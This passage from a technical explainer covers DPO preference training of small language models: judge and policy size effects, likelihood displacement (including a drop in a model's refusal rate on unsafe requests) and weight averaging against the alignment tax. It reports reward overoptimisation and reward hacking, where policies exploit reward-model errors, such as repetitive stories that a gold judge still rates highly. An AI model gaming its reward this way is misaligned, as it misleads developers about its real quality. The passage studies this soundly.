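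Larger judges generally produced better policies. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, the best gold rating rose from 1488 Elo with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1549 with 8 billion and 1719 with 14 billion. Among the reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

When policies of different sizes were trained against the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy declined first. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, were still near their best when training ended around step 460. This is the reverse of what happened to Pythia, although the largest policy still reached the highest peak.

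So a small policy is not inherently fragile under DPO, at least when a larger judge keeps labelling its latest responses. The comparison has several weak points, though:

- The peaks are in training steps, not divergence, and the small policies might have declined soon after the runs ended.
- All policies used a learning rate of 1 millionth. In the Qwen3 settings study, that was above the best chat rate for the 8-billion-parameter model and far below the best for the smallest, so it could by itself make the largest policy peak first.
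- The gold judge can miss damage. In one setting with a high gold rating, 94% of the stories opened with the same line.
- The researchers varied one size at a time from a 4-billion-parameter midpoint. They did not test every combination of policy and judge.

The policy also acts as its own reward model inside the DPO loss, so the experiment separates the policy from the judge but not from that internal reward. A cleaner test would use the log-ratios of one large DPO model to train policies of every size. Advantage-guided distillation, the teacher method of Gao, Wan and colleagues, does something similar for small students, which mostly did better than with ordinary DPO. But the method also scores every token, so the finer signal may explain the improvement.

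### When chosen responses become less likely

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as the earlier example showed. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either response in the pair.

Their explanation starts with how a model stores words as vectors. To choose the next word, the model compares its internal state with each word's vector, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Training on a pair shifts the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two vectors are very similar, their common part cancels out, and the difference may point towards some other word.

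In an invented model with one dimension, running from denial to agreement, "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2. DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The direction of the update is the position of "No" minus that of "Never", −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement. A step of +1 changes each word's score by that word's position.

| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
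|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 80% | 43% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 15% | 3% |
| Yes | +2 | 5% | 54% |

"No" went from about 5 times as likely as "Never" to 14 times as likely, so the loss improved even though the most likely answer is now "Yes".

Real models behave this way too. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the preferred words with SFT, then trained them with DPO on a single prompt per run, with one-word answers. In the runs where "Yes" was preferred to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell. Its lowest levels, averaged over ten prompts, were as follows.

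| Model | Before DPO | Lowest point during DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 96% | 27% |
| Gemma-2B | 99% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 3% |

The largest model lost the most and the middle one the least, so the results don't show that small models are damaged more, though three unrelated models aren't enough to rule out a trend. The experiment is still evidence against limited capacity as a necessary cause, which some earlier researchers had proposed, because learning one word doesn't exhaust any model's capacity.

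For longer responses, displacement depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses. If the representation claim is right and small models represent good and slightly worse responses more similarly than large models do, small models should be more vulnerable to displacement. The one-word experiment doesn't test this.

A fall in the probability of chosen responses is also not always harmful. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply, on test data as well as in training. But the usual procedure first trains the model on the chosen responses during SFT, so almost any movement away from the SFT checkpoint makes them less likely on average. In the Pythia experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only after their probability had dropped past a certain point.

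The harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using preference pairs in which many of the rejected responses were also refusals. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

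### Averaging weights and other remedies

For lost benchmark scores, the alignment tax that Bai and colleagues saw in their smaller models, one remedy needs no further training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, average the model's parameters from before and after alignment:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

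The main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, which is at the upper end of what counts as small here. Over several rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each prompt and was trained on the one that a reward model scored highest. As it learned to write responses that scored higher, it got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its answers to common-sense questions improved at first and then declined.

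Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than a stronger drift penalty and nearly all the other alternatives, which included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and training only a small set of added parameters. Mixing pretraining text into the alignment data worked better than averaging for reading comprehension but worse for common sense and translation. The largest such mixture covered only about 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining.

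Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version with a separate ratio for each third of the network. They give exact results for two 7-billion-parameter models already trained with DPO.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | After averaging | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
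| Reading comprehension | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, but by 1.5 points at most. Without the scores from before DPO, we can't tell how much of the original loss this recovers. The researchers recommend a ratio of 0.2, which by their formula gives 80% of the weight to the model from before alignment. It is surprising that the result would keep the whole benefit, so high ratios are worth trying as well as low ones.

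Averaging helps more with lost abilities than with errors in the reward. The most obvious way to limit the damage from reward errors is to stop training earlier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a drift penalty did little more than that. It made quality level off earlier but did not raise the quality reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. In the OpenLLaMA-3B experiments, when the penalty was too weak (beta below 0.05), reinforcement learning made the model collapse before it reached its highest reward. This happened in more than 20 separate runs. In the Pythia experiments, correcting for length did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

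Fresh feedback should help more. If developers retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses over $k$ rounds, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same in each round, the 2022 formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$. In the invented case, covering the distance to the peak in two rounds instead of one would add 1.2 to a gain of 1.8. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each additional round helps less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

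Online DPO gets part of this benefit because its judge evaluates new responses at every step. When Raychev and colleagues varied the drift penalty for a 4-billion-parameter policy, the weakest penalty gave the best results. The highest gold rating rose from 357 Elo with a beta of 0.1 to 1122 with a beta of 0.002. They did not repeat this test on their two smallest policies, so it is unclear whether a 0.6-billion-parameter model could tolerate as much drift.
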